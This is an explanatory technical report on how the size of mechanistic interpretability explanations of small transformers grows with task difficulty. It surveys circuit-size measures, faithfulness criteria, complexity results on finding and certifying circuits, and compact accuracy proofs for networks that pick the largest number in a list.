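# How the size of mechanistic explanations grows as synthetic tasks get harder

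## What counts as an explanation, its size, and a harder task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers have gone furthest with small networks trained on synthetic tasks, which are artificial tasks with a known correct rule, such as adding two numbers modulo 113 or picking the largest number in a list. They produce mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of how a network's weights and activations give rise to its behaviour.

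A mechanistic explanation of how a network does an easy enough task fits on a page. If the task becomes twice as hard, the explanation might need two pages, or it might need a thousand. The networks people most want to understand do things far harder than modular addition, and a method whose explanations grow as fast as in the second case will probably never work on them. As it stands, the question of how fast explanations grow is too loose to answer, because researchers measure the size of an explanation in different units, make tasks harder in different ways, and disagree about how much of the network's behaviour an explanation has to cover.

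### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that change from one input to the next are called activations. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words or, in a synthetic task, single digits or symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position, then uses those weights to copy over a transformed version of the information from those positions.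 Neurons process each position separately.

A circuit is the part of a model's computational graph responsible for some behaviour, where the nodes are the model's components and the edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output.

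The main test of such a claim is ablation, switching off or overwriting part of the network to see what it contributed. The crude version sets a component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar while removing the clue about which name repeats.

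Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a complication that recurs throughout this report. The usual account is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share directions in the space of activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat this as a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways. If it is right, a computation that looks tangled when described neuron by neuron can have a fairly short description in terms of features.

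### Units of size

The most common measure is the number of nodes or edges in a circuit, which depends heavily on what counts as a node. For Wang and colleagues, a node is a whole attention head, which in GPT-2 small holds nearly 200,000 weights. For Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Their circuit for closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Because the nodes differ so much in size, comparing these 12 nodes with the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects doesn't show how much more complicated one task is than the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object more generally that counting entities gives a very complex object and a very simple one the same weight.

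A second measure is the length of a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. This is useful for studying growth because one program covers every input length, while a circuit usually covers only one length or one sentence template. But lines, too, can vary greatly in how much they contain. A single line can hold the instruction "attend wherever the two tokens match" or an arbitrary matrix with an entry for every pair of symbols, which for 64 symbols is 4,096 numbers.

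Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead count the arithmetic steps in a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Understanding the mechanism lets the prover skip cases, so a better explanation should permit a shorter proof. They also count the free parameters that remain unexplained, which are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour in full even if everything the explanation assumes about its structure were true. The two counts tend to fall together, but not always. For networks that pick the largest of four numbers, one proof strategy takes about 2²¹ steps and leaves about 2¹³ parameters unexplained. Another takes about twice as many steps (2²²) but leaves about half as many parameters unexplained (2¹²), so which explanation is smaller depends on which count is used.

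Bits seem like a natural common unit for the size of explanations. One measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation together with whatever it leaves unexplained. Another is the length of the shortest program that would generate the explanation. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's January 2026 collection of tiny uninterpreted networks, comes with a related count called surprise accounting. Description length depends on what the reader already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it relative to a background theory, and someone who knows what a Fourier transform is needs fewer bits than someone who does not.

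A rough exchange rate between these units probably wouldn't work, as the task of finding the largest number shows. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) points out that the shortest-program complexity of an algorithm does not grow with the size of its input. The instruction "Go through the list and keep the largest number so far" is the same length whether the list has four numbers or four million. The number of steps needed to run it grows in proportion to the list, while the number of cases to check in a proof that uses no insight grows exponentially. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four and about 1.07 billion lists of five. So the ratio between two units can change as the task gets harder, and an exchange rate that held at length four would be badly wrong at length five.

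None of these units measures understanding directly. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They spent roughly a researcher-day working out each of three pruned circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple.

### Harder tasks and larger networks

A task family is a set of versions of one task that differ in a difficulty setting. The obvious setting is input length. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) train networks to find one marker among up to 30 and report the value next to it. They also train networks to check whether sequences of up to 60 parentheses balance. Another setting is the number of symbols. Addition modulo 199, which they also use, follows the same rule as addition modulo 113 but has more possible inputs.

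The number of internal states, meaning how many situations a correct procedure has to tell apart partway through the input, is less visible. For one kind of bracket nested at most three deep, the procedure must distinguish four depths, zero to three. With two kinds of bracket, it must also remember which kinds are open and in what order, which makes fifteen situations. A task can also have chained steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. In one of Gao and colleagues' Python tasks, the network first copies a variable's name to the place where the code created the variable, then uses the name to look up the variable's type. Longer chains of this kind may need more layers, but a longer list of numbers doesn't necessarily.

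Natural-language tasks rarely have a numeric difficulty setting like this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) arranges versions of the Mary-and-John task along a "complexity axis" (two people, filler, three people). This roughly orders the versions but gives no number to plot a curve against.

Changing any of a task's settings tends to change the size of the network too. Sometimes the task requires this. The networks in AlgZoo that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence need an output for every position, so a longer sequence means a larger network. Transformers have a milder version of the problem. The tables that turn tokens and positions into activations hold (n + v)d numbers for maximum length n, v symbols and width d, so adding symbols adds weights even when depth and width are fixed.

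One can vary the two separately, up to a point. Zhong and Andreas ran the same tasks at widths of 16 and 1,024. On the marker task, the narrow network reached 12.0% accuracy and the wide one 100%. On ten-digit addition, they reached 67.5% and 100%. A small network of fixed size will therefore eventually fail as the tasks get harder, leaving no successful behaviour to explain. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) comes closest to separating the two cleanly. It makes the target rule more complex, partly by enlarging the alphabet, while generally keeping the trained network the same size. More complex rules needed more training examples and longer training strings, and the trained network's size made relatively little difference. However, these results measure the data needed for training, so they don't show how long an explanation would be.

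Circuit size also depends on the training method. When Gao and colleagues forced most of a network's weights to zero during training, the circuits they later extracted were about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in ordinary networks with comparable performance on the training data. A growth curve that mixed the two kinds of network could include a roughly 16-fold difference in size unrelated to task difficulty.

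A circuit is part of a network, so its size is also limited by the network's size. If the network stays fixed, the circuit must level off however hard the task becomes, which can look like slow growth. If the network grows along with the task, the circuit may grow just because there is more network to include.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work has mostly kept the criteria's names. M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F is the average task score when everything outside the named part is ablated. Their score is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one.

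A circuit is faithful if it alone does what the whole network does, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For their 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46 against the whole network's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, if a network has two identical routes to the answer and responds when either one fires, one route alone is perfectly faithful but is only half the mechanism. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same subset K from both the circuit C and the full network M, and check that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K in the circuit. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in practice. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A set of 26 heads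 has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only a sample.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes. For every node v, there should be some set K of other nodes such that, once K is removed, removing v as well changes the score a great deal. The test removes K first because a node can look unnecessary when removed alone if another node does the same job.

Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues call "faithfulness". Barez and colleagues also report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

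### Why a size needs a standard of fidelity

An invented example shows what these criteria do to a measurement. Take a network that picks the largest of four digits, so that there are 10,000 possible lists. It has two separate routes to the answer, each three nodes long and each sufficient alone. On 0.5% of the lists it gets the answer wrong, and the errors follow no pattern. Now lengthen the list, and suppose that every extra digit adds one node to each route while the error rate stays where it was. Counting one unit for each node and one for each listed error gives these sizes:

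| Digits in the list | One route | Both routes | Both routes and every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 56 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 508 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 5,010 |

The first two explanations each match the network's output on 99.5% of lists, and only ablation distinguishes them. The network still works when the first route is cut, which the one-route explanation cannot account for. Both explanations grow by a node or two at each step. The third matches the network on every list and grows roughly tenfold at each step. The network and task family are the same in all three columns, so whether the explanation "explodes" depends on which column is meant. It also depends on the assumption that the errors have no pattern. If the network failed exactly when the two largest digits were equal, one line would replace the whole list of errors, and the sizes in the third column would shrink to almost nothing.

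Published sizes rest on different standards, so a size means very little unless its standard is given too. Huang and colleagues accept a program when it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Gao and colleagues prune each circuit until it just reaches a fixed prediction error, a loss of 0.15, and they can get as close to perfect as they like by keeping more edges. Other researchers have measured this tradeoff between size and completeness directly.

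Once a unit and a standard are fixed, growth is graceful if the size of the explanation rises in proportion to the difficulty setting or more slowly. It is explosive if the size rises exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor each time the setting goes up by one. When the setting goes from 10 to 20, an explanation that grows in proportion doubles in size, while one that doubles at every step becomes 1,024 times as large. Quadratic and cubic growth fall between graceful and explosive.

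Even then, the growth rate depends on which setting is used to measure difficulty. A plain lookup table for addition modulo p has p² entries, or 12,769 when p is 113. Its size grows quadratically with p but exponentially with the number of digits in p, since each further digit multiplies the table by about a hundred. With only two or three values of a setting, steep linear growth is hard to distinguish from the beginning of exponential growth.

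## Theoretical limits on the shortest explanation and the cost of finding it

The size of a known explanation is only an upper bound, because a shorter one may exist. Theoretical results can sometimes establish how short an explanation could be, but three problems are easy to confuse. A network might have no short explanation, it might have one that takes too long to find, or someone might have a short, correct explanation but no practical way to confirm that it is correct. More computing power won't help with the first problem. The other two are less final, since better algorithms could make searching and checking faster.

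### Bits for the explanation and bits for its errors

Description length comes from statistics, where it scores a theory by the bits for the theory plus the bits for the data, given the theory. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this two-part code to interpretability. The network's behaviour plays the part of the data and the explanation plays the part of the theory:

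total length = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation)

The second term is the cost of correcting the explanation wherever it differs from the network. Gauderis and colleagues suggest fixing a required level of faithfulness and looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the sum.

The invented network from the previous section picks the largest of four digits and gets 50 of the 10,000 possible lists wrong. The shortest encoding of those errors takes about 610 bits, of which 450 identify the lists and 160 give the wrong answers. Each extra digit multiplies the total by ten.

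That growth has an upper limit, because the network's weights already reproduce every output, including the mistakes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest code that yields it. The trained weights are one code that yields it, so the shortest complete description can't be longer than the weights plus a fixed description of the architecture. If the invented network were a one-layer transformer of width 32, it would have about 5,000 weights, or roughly 160,000 bits at 32 bits each. At seven digits, the list of errors would take about 610,000 bits. The weights would generate all of those errors in about a quarter of the space, so the errors would have to follow some pattern, though perhaps not one that anybody could put into words.

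An explanation longer than the network's weights can still help a reader, just as a textbook chapter can help someone understand a ten-line program. But it doesn't compress the weights, and its length no longer measures how much there is to know about the network.

The upper limit on explanation length depends on how precisely the weights are written. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the weights, and that the chosen precision affects the trade-off between the lengths of the two parts. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates the number of bits needed to specify a network to the share of all weight settings that behave almost identically. The larger that share, the fewer bits are needed, so a network whose weights can change a lot without much effect on its behavior has a smaller upper limit than its raw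 weight count suggests.

### A table, a set of weights and a program

The networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of k numbers from 0 to 63 are small enough that we can count every weight. Each is a one-layer transformer of width 32 with one attention head and no neurons. One 64-by-32 table turns numbers into activations and another turns activations back into numbers, which takes 4,096 weights in total. The attention head has four 32-by-32 matrices, which add another 4,096, and each position in the list adds 32 more.

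| Numbers in the list | Entries in a lookup table | Weights in the network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | 8,320 | "keep the largest so far" |
| 5 | 1.07 billion | 8,352 | the same |
| 10 | about 10¹⁸ | 8,512 | the same |
| 20 | about 10³⁶ | 8,832 | the same |

The number of weights grows in proportion to the length of the list, more slowly than the lookup table, which grows exponentially, but faster than the program, which stays nearly constant in size. The last two rows assume that width 32 is still enough for lists that long. If it is, the shortest complete explanation of these networks can grow no faster than the weights, and so cannot grow exponentially with k, however little anyone understands the networks.

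The one-line program describes the task, but a complete description of a network's outputs must also include corrections for the lists where the network disagrees with the program. Gross and colleagues' networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on lists of four, so a typical one disagrees with the program on about 13,400 lists. If those disagreements had no pattern, listing them would take about 238,000 bits, nearly all of the description's length. Sending the weights at 32 bits each takes 266,000 bits, so the program plus its corrections is barely shorter than the network. At 8 bits per weight, if the network survived the rounding, the program plus its corrections would be several times longer than the network.

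Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the program explains how the network works. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. The program steps through the list one number at a time, while the transformer processes every position at once. An explanation of the network has to describe what the attention head does, and its length is probably between one line and 8,320 weights.

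### Sparse autoencoders as compression

When nobody has reverse-engineered a network by hand, researchers have to choose what to compress. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that the goal is a short description of the network's computation, and that current methods shorten the description of a proxy, either the activations or the weights used on a given input.

Sparse autoencoders work on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat it as a two-part code. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and also the dictionary for turning them back into activations. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each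 strength takes B bits, one token costs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For a published autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text has only one active entry at a time and takes 2,006 bits, 1,999 to pick out the entry and 7 for its strength. The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies these two numbers, whereas the formula adds them. The ordinary autoencoder is still the shortest of the three, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

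This comparison somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, whereas the raw activations lose nothing beyond rounding. The per-token figure also leaves out the dictionary, which holds 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the saving offsets the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. That is very little text for a language model, but it could exceed the total number of tokens in all the possible inputs to a small synthetic task.

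The exercise does show that the description with the fewest active parts need not be the shortest. Suppose features A and B sometimes occur together. A dictionary with separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both" always has fewer active entries than one with just A and B, but it takes more bits unless the two features are strongly correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar result with images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, the sparsest memorised whole digits, the densest learned small fragments, and the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

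They also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the results. Otherwise, a reader with 25,000 features might have to study more than 300 million pairs, as well as larger groups. A short code whose parts only make sense in combination could still be a very long explanation.

### When no short explanation exists

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many computations a network of a given size can perform in superposition. Each of these computations would need its own line in an explanation. Their main test problem has m inputs that are on or off, with only a few on at once, and m′ outputs. Each output must be on exactly when two particular inputs are both on.

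The proof is essentially a counting argument. A fixed architecture needs different weights to compute different lists of pairs, so the weights need enough bits to distinguish the lists. A thousand inputs make 499,500 possible pairs, and there are about 2 to the power 18,900 ordered lists of a thousand pairs. Almost all of these lists therefore need about 18,900 bits or more. With two thousand inputs and two thousand pairs, the requirement is about 41,900 bits. It grows like m′ log m′, slightly faster than linearly. Adler and Shavit show that the same growth rate holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs below half.

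Counting arguments don't depend on how the architecture turns weights into answers, so they also apply to a written explanation from which a reader could work out the outputs. Almost all lists that pair inputs with outputs have no short explanation. But the list that pairs each input with its neighbour can be described in one line, and finding a maximum or adding modulo 113 is much more like that list than like a random one. The bound matters for networks that have learned many unrelated facts, and most synthetic tasks don't involve such facts.

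Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. In the simplest case, each pair of inputs feeds into its own random set of neurons. Each neuron subtracts one from what it receives, so it is active only if both inputs are on. A further step cleans up the interference where sets overlap. The full construction needs on the order of m′ log² m′ parameters, within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. For a random list of pairs, such a network is already close in size to its shortest explanation, so an interpreter can compress it only a little.

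Their results also show that a layer of n neurons can represent a number of features exponential in n, but on these problems can compute only on the order of n²/log n. Decoding many features from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network computes that many. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that decoding a feature doesn't establish that the network uses it later.

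It is less clear how far the exact rates generalize. Adler and Shavit's construction requires exponentially more resources as more inputs are on at once, and their lower bound weakens if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts their near-quadratic capacity with an earlier construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which a network of width d emulates circuits only about d^1.5 wide. According to the survey, the required widths depend on how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are, and whether layers must feed into further layers. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds a setting where capacity is exponential and computing a conjunction directly uses no more capacity than recovering the inputs. That result concerns how many features fit into a given width, while the counting argument concerns the bits needed to specify which pairs the network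 computes, so the two needn't conflict.

### When a short explanation is hard to find

Even if GPT-2 small contains a small circuit for a task, nobody can find it by trying every candidate, because there are roughly 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a faster method must exist. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks without attention, and treat individual neurons as the parts of a circuit.

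Their results use standard classes of difficulty. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no polynomial-time method for finding one exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, except that counterexamples are easy to check rather than solutions. A Σ₂-complete problem is probably harder still, because it involves choosing something and then checking the choice against exponentially many cases.

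| Question about a network | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons, on their own, give the network's output? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Does removing some u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons suffice, with at least one of them known to be essential? | polynomial time | open |

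("NP-hard" and "coNP-hard" mean at least as hard as the complete problems of that class.)

The hard cases stay hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Trying every set of ten neurons in a network of 10,000 would take about 3 × 10³³ checks. In this kind of search, the exponent on the network's size rises with the size of the circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either, because they rule out efficient approximation for the first two questions under each of the five definitions they consider.

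Some questions can be answered in polynomial time, such as finding neurons that fire on one given set of inputs and not on another, or finding a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods work as well as they do because they are actually solving this second problem. If so, that would also explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

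These results don't show that small circuits are rare or that circuit size grows quickly as the task gets harder. Even a three-neuron circuit can be very hard to find. The results also concern the worst case. Every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but trained networks might be regular enough to be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far points against it. Because the one-input versions are NP-complete, researchers can translate them efficiently into logical satisfiability problems, which solvers often handle well despite the same worst-case hardness. Under standard assumptions, the every-input version of the sufficient-circuit question has no such efficient translation.

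### Four meanings of "minimal"

Because the smallest circuit is so hard to find, algorithms use weaker kinds of minimality, and the choice of kind alone can change the reported size severalfold. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four kinds on a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The output is the exclusive-or of the six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

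Node v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Nodes v₄ and v₅ both compute the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four input combinations.

| Kind of circuit | What it requires besides faithfulness | Example | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular node breaks it | all six nodes | 6 |
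| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | 1 |

(Hadad and colleagues' own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five nodes, but those happen to be locally minimal too.)

All four circuits are perfectly faithful, and the largest is six times the size of the smallest. The three-node circuit would pass the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2, because removing any single node changes the answer. But v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both leaves the answer unchanged.

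Weaker kinds of minimal circuit take much less computation to find. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, an algorithm can put the components in order and use binary search to find a point where adding one more component makes an unfaithful circuit faithful. For 10,000 components, this takes about 14 tests of faithfulness. To find a locally minimal circuit, an algorithm can delete components one at a time, making repeated passes until no single component can be removed while keeping the circuit faithful, but this may take on the order of 100 million tests.

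Finding subset-minimal circuits also becomes feasible when the test of faithfulness is what Hadad and colleagues call monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass of deletions is then enough. Monotonicity fails in their toy network, where v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. They prove that a sufficiently strict test is monotonic, one that requires the circuit to match the network across a continuous range of inputs while the rest of the network takes any values from a suitably broad range.

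A search for the smallest circuit can use blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In experiments on small image classifiers, some circuits met this limit exactly, which means no smaller circuit exists for those networks at that standard of faithfulness.

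### When a short explanation is hard to certify

Proving that a small circuit is correct can take a lot of work, even after the circuit has been found. Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding networks are a mild example, since their mechanism can be described in one sentence and most of the work goes into proving how well it performs. Hadad and colleagues measured how much work certification takes on image classifiers. They found circuits both by testing faithfulness on sampled inputs and by using a verifier, a program that proves the circuit stays close to the network throughout a small neighbourhood of each input.

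On handwritten digits, the sampled circuits averaged 12.6 neurons and took 0.3 seconds to find, but only 19% of them held up throughout the neighbourhood. The certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and took about ten minutes, and all of them held up. Across the four datasets, certification made the circuits between 2% and 26% larger and took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. The proofs cover only small neighbourhoods, and the verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

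The imbalance has a theoretical reason, which is clearest in work on inputs rather than internal circuits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes sets of input features that are enough to fix a network's decision. For multilayer perceptrons, checking that a proposed set is enough is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a sufficient set within a given size exists is Σ₂-complete. Both take polynomial time for a network with no hidden layers.

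Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when an input can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. Two cases that look the same without the input but require different decisions are enough to show that removing it is unsafe, while showing that it is safe requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proves that checking whether even one input can be safely removed is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit. Choosing which inputs to keep within a budget is Σ₂-complete if some combinations of inputs can never occur. If all combinations can occur, there is a single smallest set, and the problem is only coNP-complete.

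Simas also audited a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on the 510 distinct held-out images, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion combinations of values required fifteen. The size of the explanation therefore depended on which inputs it had to cover. Fifteen isn't obviously the better answer, because some of those combinations look nothing like handwriting.

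The larger audit was feasible because the tree divides all possible inputs into 121 regions with one prediction each, so comparing regions covers every input without listing any. A trained transformer has no such list of regions, so producing a certificate that takes little compute requires first finding some comparable structure in its weights.

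## Proof length on the task of finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues found structure of this kind in the weights of their maximum-finding networks, and used it to prove how accurate the networks are without running them on every list. They trained 151 networks, identical except for the random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They also trained 604 networks on longer lists, some with more symbols, and applied the same proofs to them, which let them measure directly how proof length grows as one task gets harder.

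Each of their theorems gives a lower bound b on a particular network's average accuracy over all possible lists. To prove one, they first give a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. They then run the calculation on the particular network and record it. The general argument is short compared with the record, so the number of operations in the calculation can stand for the length of the whole proof.

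Some proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Proving that it is at least 0% accurate takes no calculation, but that bound is useless. Running the network on all 16.8 million lists proves its exact accuracy, though the proof is very long. The proofs of interest lie between these extremes. In episode 40 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), Jason Gross described interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression someone has achieved.

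### What the networks do

Each network has one attention head and no neurons, so the input can affect the answer in three ways. Attention scores set how much weight each number in the list gets. A copying table sets which answers each number makes more likely when the head attends to it. A direct path lets the last number in the list influence the answer without going through the head. The last number might also affect the attention scores, because the network gives its answer at the last position and uses the scores computed there.

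The attention head's score for a number depends almost entirely on the number's size, and rises by 1.236 on average for each increase of one. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. If a list contains 40 and 36, the 40 gets about 140 times as much weight. The copying table then favours the number with the most weight. It is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

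The other effects are small. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%, and the direct path contributes very little. They worked all this out by inspecting one network, then checked summary statistics for all 151.

### How understanding removes cases

The proof by Gross and colleagues only has to check lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This is because attention produces a weighted average. For the list 12, 40, 7, 23, any wrong answer's lead over the right one therefore lies between its leads on the simpler lists 12, 40, 12, 23 and 7, 40, 7, 23. If the network gets both simpler lists right, it must get the original right too. Position has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the least favourable arrangement.

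This saves a lot of work. Suppose a list of four numbers contains one 40, ends in 23, and has numbers smaller than 40 in the other two places. Each check uses one smaller number, which can take 40 values, so there are 40 checks. If all of them succeed, they certify 3 × 40² = 4,800 lists. For lists of five with one 40 and a final 23, 40 checks certify 256,000 lists, and for lists of twenty they certify about 10³⁰. Longer lists add some work, because the proof needs a separate set of checks for each possible count of smaller numbers and each check takes longer, but most of the extra lists need no extra checks. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of checks grows with the cube of the number of symbols.

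For its length to grow more slowly than cubically, a proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do so because attention rises steeply with the size of the number. A number far below the largest gets so little weight that it barely matters which number it is, so the proof can treat all such numbers as if they were the most harmful one. The proof has to set how large a gap counts as far below, and a gap of between one and five is usually enough. Lists whose second-largest number falls inside the gap count as errors, even if the network gets them right. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, about 6.9% of lists were counted as errors for this reason.

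Sub-cubic proofs also consider parts of the network separately, so they can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. One term might be at its worst when the largest number is 10 and another when it is 60, although a list has only one largest number. If one term depends almost entirely on the largest number, the proof can move that term's average into the other term and bound only what is left. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". It raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation. They could apply it because they already knew which terms barely varied.

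Approximating the attention scores can shorten the proof further. The scores form a 64 × 64 table, with one entry for each pair of a last number and an attended number. Since the last number hardly matters, a single pattern accounts for nearly the whole table. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest pattern, is about 620 times the second largest. A proof can use that pattern in place of the table and bound the error. There are ten ways to bound this error, five ways to handle the direct path, and a choice of whether to use the mean+diff trick when combining the parts, which gives 100 sub-cubic strategies. The cubic and brute-force proofs bring the total to 102.

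### What each proof costs and guarantees

In the table, v is the number of symbols, k the length of the list and d the network's width. The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks with v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32.

| Proof | Cost formula | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
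| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, single-pattern attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters that a proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary table of 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ lists, which has 64⁵ or 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof assumes the three routes but treats each as an arbitrary 64 × 64 table. Two small tables for the effects of position bring the total to 12,800 entries, which is far fewer than brute force but still more than the network's 8,320 weights. Only the proofs at about 2¹² leave clearly fewer unexplained parameters than the network has weights, roughly half as many.

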